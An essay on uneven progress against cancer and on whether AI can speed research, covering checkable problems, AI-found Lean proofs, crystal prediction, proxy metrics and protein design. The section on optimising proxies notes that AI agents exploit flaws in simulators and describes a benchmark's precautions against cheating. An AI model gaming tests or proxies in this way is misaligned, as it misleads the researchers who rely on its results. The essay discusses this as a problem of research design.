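Very small trials made the change in testicular cancer obvious. *The treatment of metastatic germ-cell testicular tumours with bleomycin, etoposide and cis-platin* (Peckham, Barrett and colleagues, 1983) reports on 43 men whose cancer had spread, 40 of whom were alive at the time of the report. Some had been followed for only eight months, but *Germ cell tumour chemotherapy* (Horwich, 1989) cites 229 patients treated by an Indiana group from 1974 to 1980, and relapse was rare among them after three years. Doctors also give cisplatin for lung, bladder and ovarian cancers. It often shrinks them but seldom cures them once they have spread widely. Testicular cancer cells are unusually prone to self-destruct when their DNA is damaged, which nobody knew when doctors first tried the drug.

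Chronic myeloid leukaemia has the simplest cause of any common leukaemia. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia saw that patients' cancer cells had an abnormally short chromosome. Others showed in 1973 that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, and in the 1980s that the swap fuses two genes into one. The fused gene makes an enzyme that tells the cell to keep dividing. Chemists then looked for a molecule to block the enzyme and found imatinib, which US regulators approved in 2001. In the main trial, 83% of the patients who started on it were alive ten years later.

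Imatinib works far less well in patients who start it in the final phase of the disease, when the cells have picked up many further mutations. Most of these patients respond and then relapse within months. The drug and its target are the same as in patients who start earlier, so the difference must come from other changes in the cells.

Most of the progress against cervical and lung cancer came from preventing tumours. Nearly all cervical cancers start with a human papillomavirus infection, and the two strains that Harald zur Hausen's group identified in the early 1980s cause about 70% of them. Screening had already cut deaths by finding abnormal tissue early when a vaccine arrived in 2006. In England, cervical cancer was 87% less common among women offered the vaccine at age 12 or 13 than among earlier generations. Studies had tied lung cancer to smoking by 1950, but the death rate among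 American men kept rising for another forty years, because people were slow to quit and tumours take decades to develop in damaged lungs.

### How tumours outlast their treatment

Drugs usually shrink cancers that have spread, and the cancers usually come back. The reason is mostly arithmetic.

A tumour about a centimetre across holds roughly a billion cells. They all descend from one cell, but each division copies six billion letters of DNA and makes a few mistakes, so the cells come to differ from one another. Oncologists call this variety heterogeneity. If one cell in ten million carries a change that protects it from drug A, about 100 cells in the tumour are resistant before the patient takes the first dose.

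Drug A kills all the rest. The scan looks clear, and the patient feels well. But if the 100 survivors double every two weeks, they become a billion cells again after 23 doublings, or about eleven months. The new tumour descends entirely from resistant cells, so drug A no longer works. Drug B would now kill most of it, but 100 of the new billion cells resist B, and the tumour grows back again.

When both drugs are given at the start, a cell must resist both to survive. If one cell in ten million resists B, as with A, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both. A tumour of a billion cells then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing one. This was the reasoning behind Pinkel's combinations.

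Combining drugs fails to cure most advanced solid tumours. These tumours are larger, perhaps a trillion cells, and many have damaged machinery for copying and repairing DNA, so resistance is more common. If one cell in 100,000 resists each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, a trillion-cell cancer contains about 100 cells that resist both. Often they are not independent, because one change, such as a pump that pushes drugs out of the cell, can defeat several drugs at once. Doctors can't add a third and fourth drug at full dose, because the side effects would kill the patient.

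Glioblastoma has most of these problems. Its cells spread through healthy brain tissue, so surgeons cannot remove them all, and a barrier around the brain's blood vessels keeps many drugs out. The best-known advance, adding the drug temozolomide to radiotherapy, raised median survival from 12.1 to 14.6 months in a trial published in 2005.

A later trial tested a vaccine called rindopepimut against a mutant growth signal that appears in roughly a quarter to a third of these tumours. Median survival was 20.1 months with the vaccine and 20.0 without it. More than half of the regrown tumours that doctors examined had lost the mutant signal, which much of the tumour didn't need in order to grow. The loss was as common in patients who had not had the vaccine.

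### RAS, the "undruggable" target

RAS proteins are switches that signal a cell to grow. The switch is on while the protein holds a small molecule called GTP, and it turns off when the protein breaks the GTP down. Mutations in KRAS, the RAS protein that matters most in cancer, keep the switch on. Dana-Farber's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer* reports that more than 90% of pancreatic cancer patients have such a mutation.

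The obvious drug would sit in the pocket where GTP binds. Imatinib and many similar drugs block other enzymes this way, by occupying the pocket for their fuel, ATP. But KRAS holds GTP about a million times more tightly than those enzymes hold ATP, according to *The path to the clinic*, a review of the first KRAS drugs. Cells are also full of GTP. The rest of the protein is small and smooth, with no obvious place for a drug to grip. Companies also tried to stop KRAS from attaching to the cell membrane, where it works, but the protein has a second way of attaching, as Kano (2026) explains in *Precision Targeting of KRAS-Mutant Cancers*. As late as 2013, the review *Activated Ras as a Therapeutic Target* reported that no drug that blocked activated RAS had done well enough in trials to win approval.

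That same year, chemists in Kevan Shokat's laboratory in California found a second pocket, which opens only some of the time. Their compounds worked only on one mutant form, G12C, because they bond to an amino acid that the mutation introduces. Their work led to sotorasib, which shrank about 41% of the lung cancers in its phase 2 trial and won approval in 2021.

The first result for patients was modest. *Targeting KRASG12C in non-small cell lung cancer* describes the phase 3 trial, in which 345 patients received either sotorasib or docetaxel, an older chemotherapy. The cancer took a median of 5.6 months to progress with sotorasib and 4.5 with docetaxel. Median survival was no better, at 10.6 months with sotorasib and 11.3 with docetaxel. A quarter of the docetaxel patients switched to sotorasib when their cancer progressed, which may have hidden a survival benefit, though probably not a large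 one.

Daraxonrasib did much better. It binds to another protein in the cell, cyclophilin A, and the pair then binds to RAS while RAS is switched on, which stops it from passing on its signal. It works on many RAS mutations, not only G12C. The phase 3 trial, described in OncLive's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026), enrolled 500 patients whose pancreatic cancer had spread and who had already had one round of chemotherapy. Researchers randomly assigned 248 to a daily daraxonrasib pill and 252 to another chemotherapy chosen by their doctor.

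| Outcome, all patients | Daraxonrasib | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 13.2 months | 6.7 months |
| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Tumour shrank substantially | 31.6% | 11.2% |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 43.6% | 57.5% |

At any given time, patients on daraxonrasib were 60% less likely to die than those on chemotherapy. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, but that can hardly bias a count of deaths. These figures come from an early analysis, after a median follow-up of 8.5 months. Early analyses tend to overstate a drug's benefit, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. The FDA, the US drug regulator, approved daraxonrasib in August 2026, six and a half months before its deadline.

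Daraxonrasib is not a cure. In half the patients, the cancer was growing again or had killed them within about seven months. Kano describes how tumours escape the earlier KRAS drugs when new mutations change the shape of the pocket, the cell makes extra copies of the KRAS gene, or other growth signals take over. Several of these changes can occur at once in the same patient. Doctors are now trying the drug earlier in treatment and with chemotherapy. In a small trial reported in CURE's *Rasonque Plus Chemo Shows Lasting Responses in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), tumours shrank in 60.7% of 61 previously untreated patients, and about 77% were alive after a year.

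AI seems to have played little part. The abstract of the chemists' 2025 paper, reproduced in IBDC's *9BG8 image*, describes a "structure-guided" search in which they altered a compound step by step while checking how it fitted the protein. Patients were already taking the drug in trials in 2022.

The pessimists were right that blocking the GTP pocket of RAS was a poor route to a drug. *The Ins and Outs of RAS Effector Complexes* still called it "hopeless" in 2021, and neither sotorasib nor daraxonrasib works that way. The pessimists' mistake was to conclude from the failure of that route that RAS itself could not be drugged. Researchers had also long agreed, correctly, that a RAS drug would matter if anyone could make one.

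### Cancer vaccines

A therapeutic cancer vaccine teaches the immune system to attack a tumour that the patient already has. In *Artificial intelligence and mRNA vaccines are not going to cure cancer*, the oncologist Prasad wrote that before 2026, researchers had studied hundreds of these vaccines over 50 years and US regulators had approved one. He doubted even that one, because patients in its comparison group got the vaccine late in place of standard treatment. He thought the vaccines probably failed because patients' immune systems could not respond, in which case a better way of delivering them would not help.

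Moderna and Merck make a different vaccine for each patient. Surgeons remove the tumour, and the companies read its DNA and choose up to 34 mutated protein fragments that healthy cells lack. They then make messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries the instructions for those fragments into the patient's cells. The immune system learns to attack any remaining cancer cells that carry the fragments. Patients also take pembrolizumab, a drug that stops tumours from switching off immune cells.

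The phase 3 trial enrolled 1,137 people whose melanoma, a skin cancer, had been completely removed by surgery but was likely to return. Everyone got pembrolizumab. Two thirds also got the vaccine, and the rest got a placebo. In August 2026 the companies announced that the vaccine had met the trial's primary endpoint, the time until the cancer came back or the patient died. It was the first late-stage success for an mRNA cancer vaccine, according to Ynetnews' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026).

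*Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports the full figures, which came out in October. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccinated patients were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the others, so the vaccine prevented one recurrence or death for about every eight people vaccinated. The two groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still getting their doses. After that the vaccinated group did better, as one would expect if the immune system takes time to respond. Severe side effects were about as common in both groups. Recurrence-free survival is a surrogate endpoint, and the data on overall survival are still too immature to show whether the vaccinated patients will live longer. Moderna's shares fell 21% because investors had hoped for better results.

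Prasad's base rate was sound, but the new vaccine differed from most of the old ones in ways relevant to his own explanation. Earlier trials had mostly treated people with advanced cancer, whose immune systems had already failed to control it. The new vaccine's patients had little or no cancer left and also took a drug that helps immune cells work. Melanoma suits the approach too, because sunlight causes many mutations that a vaccine can target. There was also direct evidence from a phase 2 trial, in which the combination cut the risk of recurrence or death by 49%. Prasad dismissed that trial as too small and unreliable, but it turned out to be a fairly good guide. He may still be right that vaccines won't cure most cancers, since the trial covered one favourable type.

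Moderna used machine learning only to help choose the mutations for each patient's vaccine. Everyone in the vaccine group received a vaccine whose mutations were chosen this way, so the trial cannot show how much the method contributed.

### Which features were visible beforehand

Three features look as if they might separate the successes from the failures: a single cause, a known target and quick feedback from patients.

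| Cancer | Single main cause | Known target | Quick feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood leukaemia | No | No | Yes |
| Testicular | No | No | Yes |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | Yes | Yes, by the 1980s | Yes |
| Cervical | Yes, a virus | Yes | No |
| Lung | Mostly, smoking | Not needed | No |
| Glioblastoma | No | Partly | Yes |
| Pancreatic | No | Yes, KRAS | Yes |

None of these conditions is enough alone. Doctors get feedback quickly in glioblastoma and pancreatic cancer, because patients get worse within months. That helped little, since doctors had no treatment good enough to be worth refining, whereas Pinkel started with drugs that already put most children into remission. Knowing the target was not enough either. Biologists knew by the late 1980s that most pancreatic cancers carry a KRAS mutation, but patients waited more than thirty years for a drug that targeted it.

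Progress has been most reliable against cancers for which biologists found a single cause of most cases. People eventually prevented or controlled these diseases. The causes were apparent long beforehand, in 1950 for lung cancer and 1960 for chronic myeloid leukaemia. But these are only three cancers, and anyone choosing them now knows how they turned out.

Two other factors mattered as much, but researchers could discover them only by trying. One was whether a drug could bind to its target, and the other was whether a cancer's cells were unusually easy to kill. More intelligence might well have helped with the first. Researchers spent most of the forty years between the discovery of the short chromosome and imatinib working out what the chromosome did, and better reasoning could shorten that kind of delay. More intelligence would have done much less for lung cancer, because researchers had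 worked out by the 1950s that smoking was the main cause, and what remained was to get people to stop.

The features are less useful for predicting when progress will come. A forecaster in 1965 who ranked cancers by how well scientists understood their causes would have put lung cancer and chronic myeloid leukaemia near the top. Childhood leukaemia, which had killed every patient in the two-drug trial, and advanced testicular cancer would have been near the bottom. Within about twelve years, doctors could cure around half of the children with leukaemia and most of the men with testicular cancer. The lung cancer death rate among American men kept rising until 1990, and imatinib, the drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, arrived in 2001.

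## Whether an answer can be checked quickly

Donald Pinkel could improve his leukaemia treatment quickly partly because he saw within weeks whether a change had worked. AI researchers look for a similar property when they choose problems. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Demis Hassabis listed three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI:

1. The possible answers form a vast space of combinations.
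2. There is a clear objective, such as a score for the system to push up or down.
3. There is a lot of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

The board game Go fits all three conditions well. It has about 10^170 possible positions, the objective is to win, and a program can generate its own data by playing against itself. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis explained that DeepMind's systems learn from data which answers are plausible, then search only those, using the objective as a guide. He thinks many scientific problems fit these conditions.

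Cancer drugs easily meet the first condition, since chemists often put the number of possible drug-sized molecules at around 10^60. The objective is also clear, since everyone agrees that patients should live longer, but measuring whether a drug achieves this takes years and costs millions. A clear objective therefore isn't enough unless people can also measure it cheaply. An answer is checkable if there is a cheap, quick and faithful test for it, where "faithful" means that the answers that pass are the ones people wanted.

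### Why a cheap, exact check matters so much

If an AI system has one chance in 100,000 of solving a problem each time it tries, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a million attempts will produce about ten right answers. If a test can identify them for a few cents per attempt, the problem is solved. Without a test, nobody can tell the right answers from the nearly one million wrong ones.

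The test also has to be accurate. If ten of a million candidate answers are right and the test passes one wrong answer in a thousand, about 1,000 wrong answers will pass along with the ten right ones, so about 99% of the answers that pass will be wrong.

Developers can also use the results of a quick test to train a system to make more attempts of the kind that passed. If this raises the chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the next problem of the same difficulty takes a hundredth as many attempts. Developers can't train a system this way on clinical trials that each take several years.

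Quick tests also help with long arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is about one in 23,000. But if software tests each step as the system writes it, the system can redo the faulty ones. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that a science is harder to automate when feedback on a system's errors takes more resources to get and is less complete. They doubt that AI can do natural science without people, but they accept that it can do mathematics, where software accepts a proof or returns a detailed error report within seconds.

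### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

The software is usually Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. Mathematicians have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems in Lean. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop that finished a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, a classic result on how common prime numbers are. Anyone can now reuse the intermediate results, so Lean becomes easier to use as the library grows.

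Lean checks a proof only against the statement that people write down, so a valid proof of a misstated problem would not settle the original one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described adding the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof.

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros lie at the negative even numbers. Riemann hypothesized that all the others lie on a single line in the complex plane, which would mean that the count of primes always stays close to the value given by a simple formula.

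In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis, but had found a related result about the primes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself "no closer to being solved". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who had examined the August result, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper.

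The next day, Lean's users certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several separately written proof checkers then accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that, on powerful computers, one checker took just over three minutes and another 28 minutes to verify the solution to a problem that had been open for 167 years.

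People will need much longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by 25 November a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, had cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Rubinstein's own explanation for human readers was 265 pages long by then and still assumed thirteen of the steps without proof.

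By his own account, Alpöge chose the line of attack, which adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler analogue of the problem, and worked out how two ideas might combine in a toy version. Claude then supplied many of the advanced techniques, some of which Alpöge says he has not mastered. He dates the first key step to 6 October, so the work took about six weeks.

On that same day in October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many variables, where each rule links two of them so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some puzzles, one choice of values can satisfy almost every rule, and in others no choice satisfies more than a small fraction. Khot conjectured that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists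 unless P = NP (a question discussed below). It follows that for many optimisation problems, the standard approximate methods are already about as good as fast methods can be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

Then, on 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by its AI, also with a Lean proof. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Most experts thought any method would need a number of steps that grew exponentially with n, but OpenAI's AI found one that needs a number that grows more slowly. Anthropic posted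 its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow.

These were the most famous of many results. Williams (2026) counts 706 significant ones that OpenAI released at once in October (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

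But people posed all three of these questions. Hassabis told Manyika that coming up with a conjecture as good as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem, and that AI systems could not yet do it. Lean can't test whether a question is worth asking.

It also doesn't help with proofs that exist only in prose. In August, Alpöge announced that a six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that experts would struggle with it. Readers of such a paper have to check every step themselves, which can take months.

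### Checkable problems that are still open

A quick, exact check is not enough to guarantee that AI can solve a problem. As of late November 2026, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture were still open, even though Lean could test a proof or disproof of any of them as easily as it tested the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. P versus NP asks whether a computer that can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem can always find a solution quickly too.

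Some open problems may need a better idea than any person or machine has had. Complexity theorists have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle P versus NP, so an AI system that recombines those methods will fail however many times it tries. In September 2026 a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) disagreed with the prediction in a recent post there that no solution would come soon. The reader thought a proof might be a very long mixture of familiar ideas with nothing surprising in it. The 17 million lines that appeared two months later make this easier to believe, although Alpöge's proof also contained new ideas.

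Elliptic curves illustrate the difference between checking examples and checking a general claim. They are given by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. To show that a curve has rank at least 32, a mathematician lists 32 solutions and a computer confirms that they are independent. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. But mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. Each new record rules out any limit below it, but no number of records can show that there is no limit. A general proof could be checked, but searching for record curves doesn't lead to one.

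In the earlier calculation, a million attempts were enough because each had one chance in 100,000 of succeeding. If the chance is one in 10^30, even a perfect test is of no practical use. Glioblastoma is a similar case in medicine, since quick feedback has helped so little there.

But the fact that some problems remain open is only weak evidence that AI will never solve them. Claude failed on the Riemann hypothesis in August and helped prove it in November. Lean can show which step of a proof failed, but not whether the approach will eventually work, so there may be little visible progress on a problem until shortly before it is solved.

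People disagree about how far this success will extend outside mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the same methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. The two views differ less than they seem to about cancer in the next few years, because a definite test of a cancer drug takes years.

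### Predicted crystals

Materials science is an intermediate case. A computer can score a proposed new material within hours, but the score is a proxy measure, a quick substitute for measuring the result that matters.

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be candidates for making in the laboratory. The predictions could be checked quickly with density functional theory, which estimates a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. A crystal passes if no combination of other known compounds made of the same elements has a lower energy, because otherwise it would tend to break down into them. GNoME proposed crystals, the calculation scored them, and the developers retrained GNoME on the scores. After several rounds, the share of proposals that passed rose from under 6% to over 80%.

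This is much the same loop that works in mathematics, and it made GNoME very good at proposing crystals that pass the calculation. The calculation treats a crystal as perfectly ordered, ignores the effects of heat, and doesn't show whether anyone can make the crystal or would want to. It is still a useful guide, since other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. But in 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements.

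Developers built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, to close the gap between prediction and experiment. In 2023 they reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target compounds suggested by calculations. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software compared the samples' X-ray patterns with those expected for the targets.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations assumed two different metals occupied separate, regular positions in the crystal. In a real sample the metals often share the same positions at random, and the disordered crystal is usually a compound that chemists already know. The critics thought this probably explained two thirds of the claimed successes. Gerbrand Ceder, who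 led the A-Lab team, replied that the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and acknowledged that a person could analyse the samples more carefully.

Much the same thing seems to have happened with Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, which generates crystals with properties the user asks for. As a demonstration, researchers made one of them, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that it appeared to be a disordered compound that chemists had described in the 1970s.

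The systems are better at proposing stable crystals than older methods, so these mistakes are not a reason to dismiss them. The problem was how people interpreted a success. The A-Lab's physical test should have caught the calculation's errors, but the software that analyzed the X-ray patterns looked for the ordered crystals the calculation had predicted, so it also assumed the crystals were ordered. An independent check must be able to reject results that the first check accepted.

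Even a perfect test of stability would not show what a material is useful for. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes, which could replace the liquid in today's batteries. A good one must conduct ions well, remain stable where it touches the electrodes and be cheap to manufacture. No single quick calculation covers all of this, so people have to choose which property to optimise. Bisht and colleagues worry that researchers choose whatever is easiest to measure. They cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by nearly 5% as AI spread.

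### Cancer's quick tests and slow ones

Cancer researchers have quick tests too, and the quickest are the furthest from what patients care about.

| Check | Typical time | How well a pass predicts the result that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof | Minutes to hours | Exactly, if the statement is right |
| Calculation finds a crystal stable | Hours | Fairly well for stability, poorly for usefulness |
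| A molecule binds to its target protein | Days | Poorly |
| A drug shrinks tumours in mice | Weeks to months | Poorly |
| A drug shrinks tumours in patients | Months | Moderately, depending on the cancer |
| Patients live longer in a randomised trial | Years | Directly |

An AI system can propose molecules that bind to a protein, and a laboratory can test thousands of them in a few weeks, so finding molecules that bind should be a tractable problem. But a molecule can bind tightly and still fail as a cancer drug because it never reaches the tumour, poisons the liver, or binds to a protein the cancer doesn't depend on.

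Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026) expect fields where computers can check answers to advance faster than others. They argue that when ideas take almost no effort to generate, the backlog moves to laboratory experiments. In cancer research, it would then move to clinical trials.

Tumour shrinkage in patients is a much better test than binding, but it can still mislead. Of the two RAS drugs, sotorasib shrank a larger share of tumours in lung cancer than daraxonrasib did in pancreatic cancer, but only the patients on daraxonrasib lived longer than those on chemotherapy. A system trained to maximise shrinkage would favour a result like sotorasib's.

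### What happens when people optimise a proxy hard

Searching more candidates makes a flawed proxy more misleading. Suppose that candidate drugs vary in their true benefit, and that a quick test measures this benefit plus a random error of about the same size. If a researcher tests 100 drugs and picks the highest scorer, its benefit will on average be only half what its score suggests, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. If she tests a million drugs, the winner will be about twice as good, so the larger search is still worthwhile in this case. But its benefit will again be only half what its score suggests, so the gap between score and benefit will be twice as large.

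Testing more drugs can lead a researcher to pick a worse one. Suppose now that one drug in 100,000 is useless but scores well on the test. Such compounds are common in real screening, where some molecules glow by themselves in a test that measures light, and others clump together and clog up the protein. Among 100 drugs there will probably be none of them, and the researcher picks a good drug. Among a million there will be about ten, and if they score higher than any real drug could, they take the top ten places and she picks a useless one.

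An AI system that trains on the scores can make this worse, because it will learn to produce more answers that score well only because of flaws in the test. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at exploiting such flaws in simulators, and recommend using simulations as filters before real experiments, not as replacements for them.

*Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of real-world problems with precautions against cheating. One problem is to design the shells of harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Finding out whether patients benefit might take years, so the benchmark uses laboratory measurements of how well the shells work. The developers hide the scoring data from the AI system and disqualify attempts that use leaked answers. A separate review grades how the system reached its result, without knowing its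 score. These precautions make cheating harder, but they don't make laboratory measurements a better guide to what happens in patients.

Improving the proxy itself may help more. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, doctors can now look for a single remaining cancer cell among 100,000 or more normal ones. In April 2024 an FDA advisory committee voted 12 to 0 to let drug makers use the absence of detectable cancer as an endpoint for early approval. This can save years, because patients reach that endpoint long before the disease would have returned. But to show that the test predicted how patients would fare, researchers had to pool data from earlier trials that followed thousands of patients for years.

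## Whether the data, or a simulator, exists

AI systems need data to learn from, unless a simulator can generate it. The myeloma researchers had old trials to draw on, and AlphaFold, which earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, learned from one of the best datasets in biology.

### The data behind AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can stick to. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow. Transformer reports that a doctoral student can spend most of their twenties getting a handful of proteins to stay isolated long enough to photograph.

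In 1971 crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began with seven protein structures. Each entry gives a protein's amino acids and the positions of its atoms in a standard format. Leading journals later refused to publish a structure unless the researchers had deposited it, so the archive came to hold most of the structures the field measured. DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures.

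AlphaFold also used a much larger source of data, the billions of protein sequences that DNA sequencing had produced. Related proteins in different species usually fold into nearly the same shape, although their amino acids differ. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one and helps hold the protein together. A mutation that reverses the first charge will often break the protein unless another mutation reverses the second. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of species, and a program can infer that they probably touch. AlphaFold's accuracy dropped sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

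The answer also had a known form, a position for every atom, so anyone could compare a prediction with a measurement. A contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has made this comparison every two years since 1994. The organisers send teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, and the teams predict the shapes.

The main CASP score runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom.) A prediction with 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2 and all of them within 4 scores 85. Above about 90, the errors are similar to those of laboratory measurement.

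On the hardest proteins, which resembled nothing in the archive, the best team typically scored about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold raised this to about 59 in 2018, and the second reached 87 in 2020, with a median score of 92.4 across all the 2020 proteins. Every team could use the same archive, and it grew only modestly between 2018 and 2020, so nearly all of the 28-point gain between those years came from better methods.

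### What AlphaFold left unsolved

AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins, which DeepMind released in 2021, were confident for only 58% of the amino acids. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold also predicts what is essentially a static structure, while real proteins move. The pocket in KRAS that led to sotorasib is open only some of the time, so an accurate prediction of the protein's usual shape could easily miss it.

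AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together, which the 2020 system didn't do. Newer systems such as Boltz-2 also estimate how tightly the two bind. These systems help chemists, but they don't predict a drug's effect on patients. Sotorasib binds to its target as its designers intended, yet it did not lengthen patients' lives in its phase 3 trial.

*Transformer* gives another example. Before a breast tumour spreads, it releases proteins into the blood that prepare other organs for the cancer. Knowing the shape of all these proteins wouldn't explain why they have this effect or how to stop it.

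### Designing new proteins

AlphaFold and its successors have made a related problem, protein design, much easier. A designer can propose a new protein, use a folding model to predict whether it will fold and bind its target, and discard most candidates without making them. The folding model is a rough simulator, trained on data from the Protein Data Bank.

Developers have mostly tried this on minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a larger one. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) says that designing a binder has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. In the experiment it describes, Claude designed binders against 16 targets, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they attached. One target clumped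 together and gave no usable result. Claude found a working binder for 14 of the other 15.

OpenAI reported its own test in November, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The table gives the results. OpenAI's figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), and Anthropic's total comes from Vonk's *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (2026).

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
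|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: new minibinders | 1,320 | 354 (27%) |
| OpenAI: new minibinders for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| OpenAI: new binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| OpenAI: rewritten fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The two high percentages are for an easier task, rewriting parts of proteins that already bound. The two results for new minibinders are hard to compare because the companies divided the work between general and specialised models differently. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes with reasoning and ordinary code, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, but nobody ran it side by side with GPT-6.2.

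Claude's higher rate depended heavily on other people's tools. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, notes that Claude ran programs that protein designers already use every day. It followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) that explained which tools to use, what might go wrong and which scores to trust. The main run took 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, credits the success mainly to ESMFold2, a new folding model that the prompt told Claude to use for scoring its designs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a general AI system can carry out an expert's procedure, but weaker evidence that it could have devised it.

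Both companies measured whether the proteins attached to their targets in a laboratory, not whether they changed anything in a cell or a patient.

### Predicting how cells respond

Cells are much harder to predict than proteins. If a computer could predict how a cell responds to any change, researchers could use it to run thousands of cancer drug tests a day. Virtual cell models are built to do this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists several major ones released in 2025 and notes that their predictions still need checking in the laboratory.

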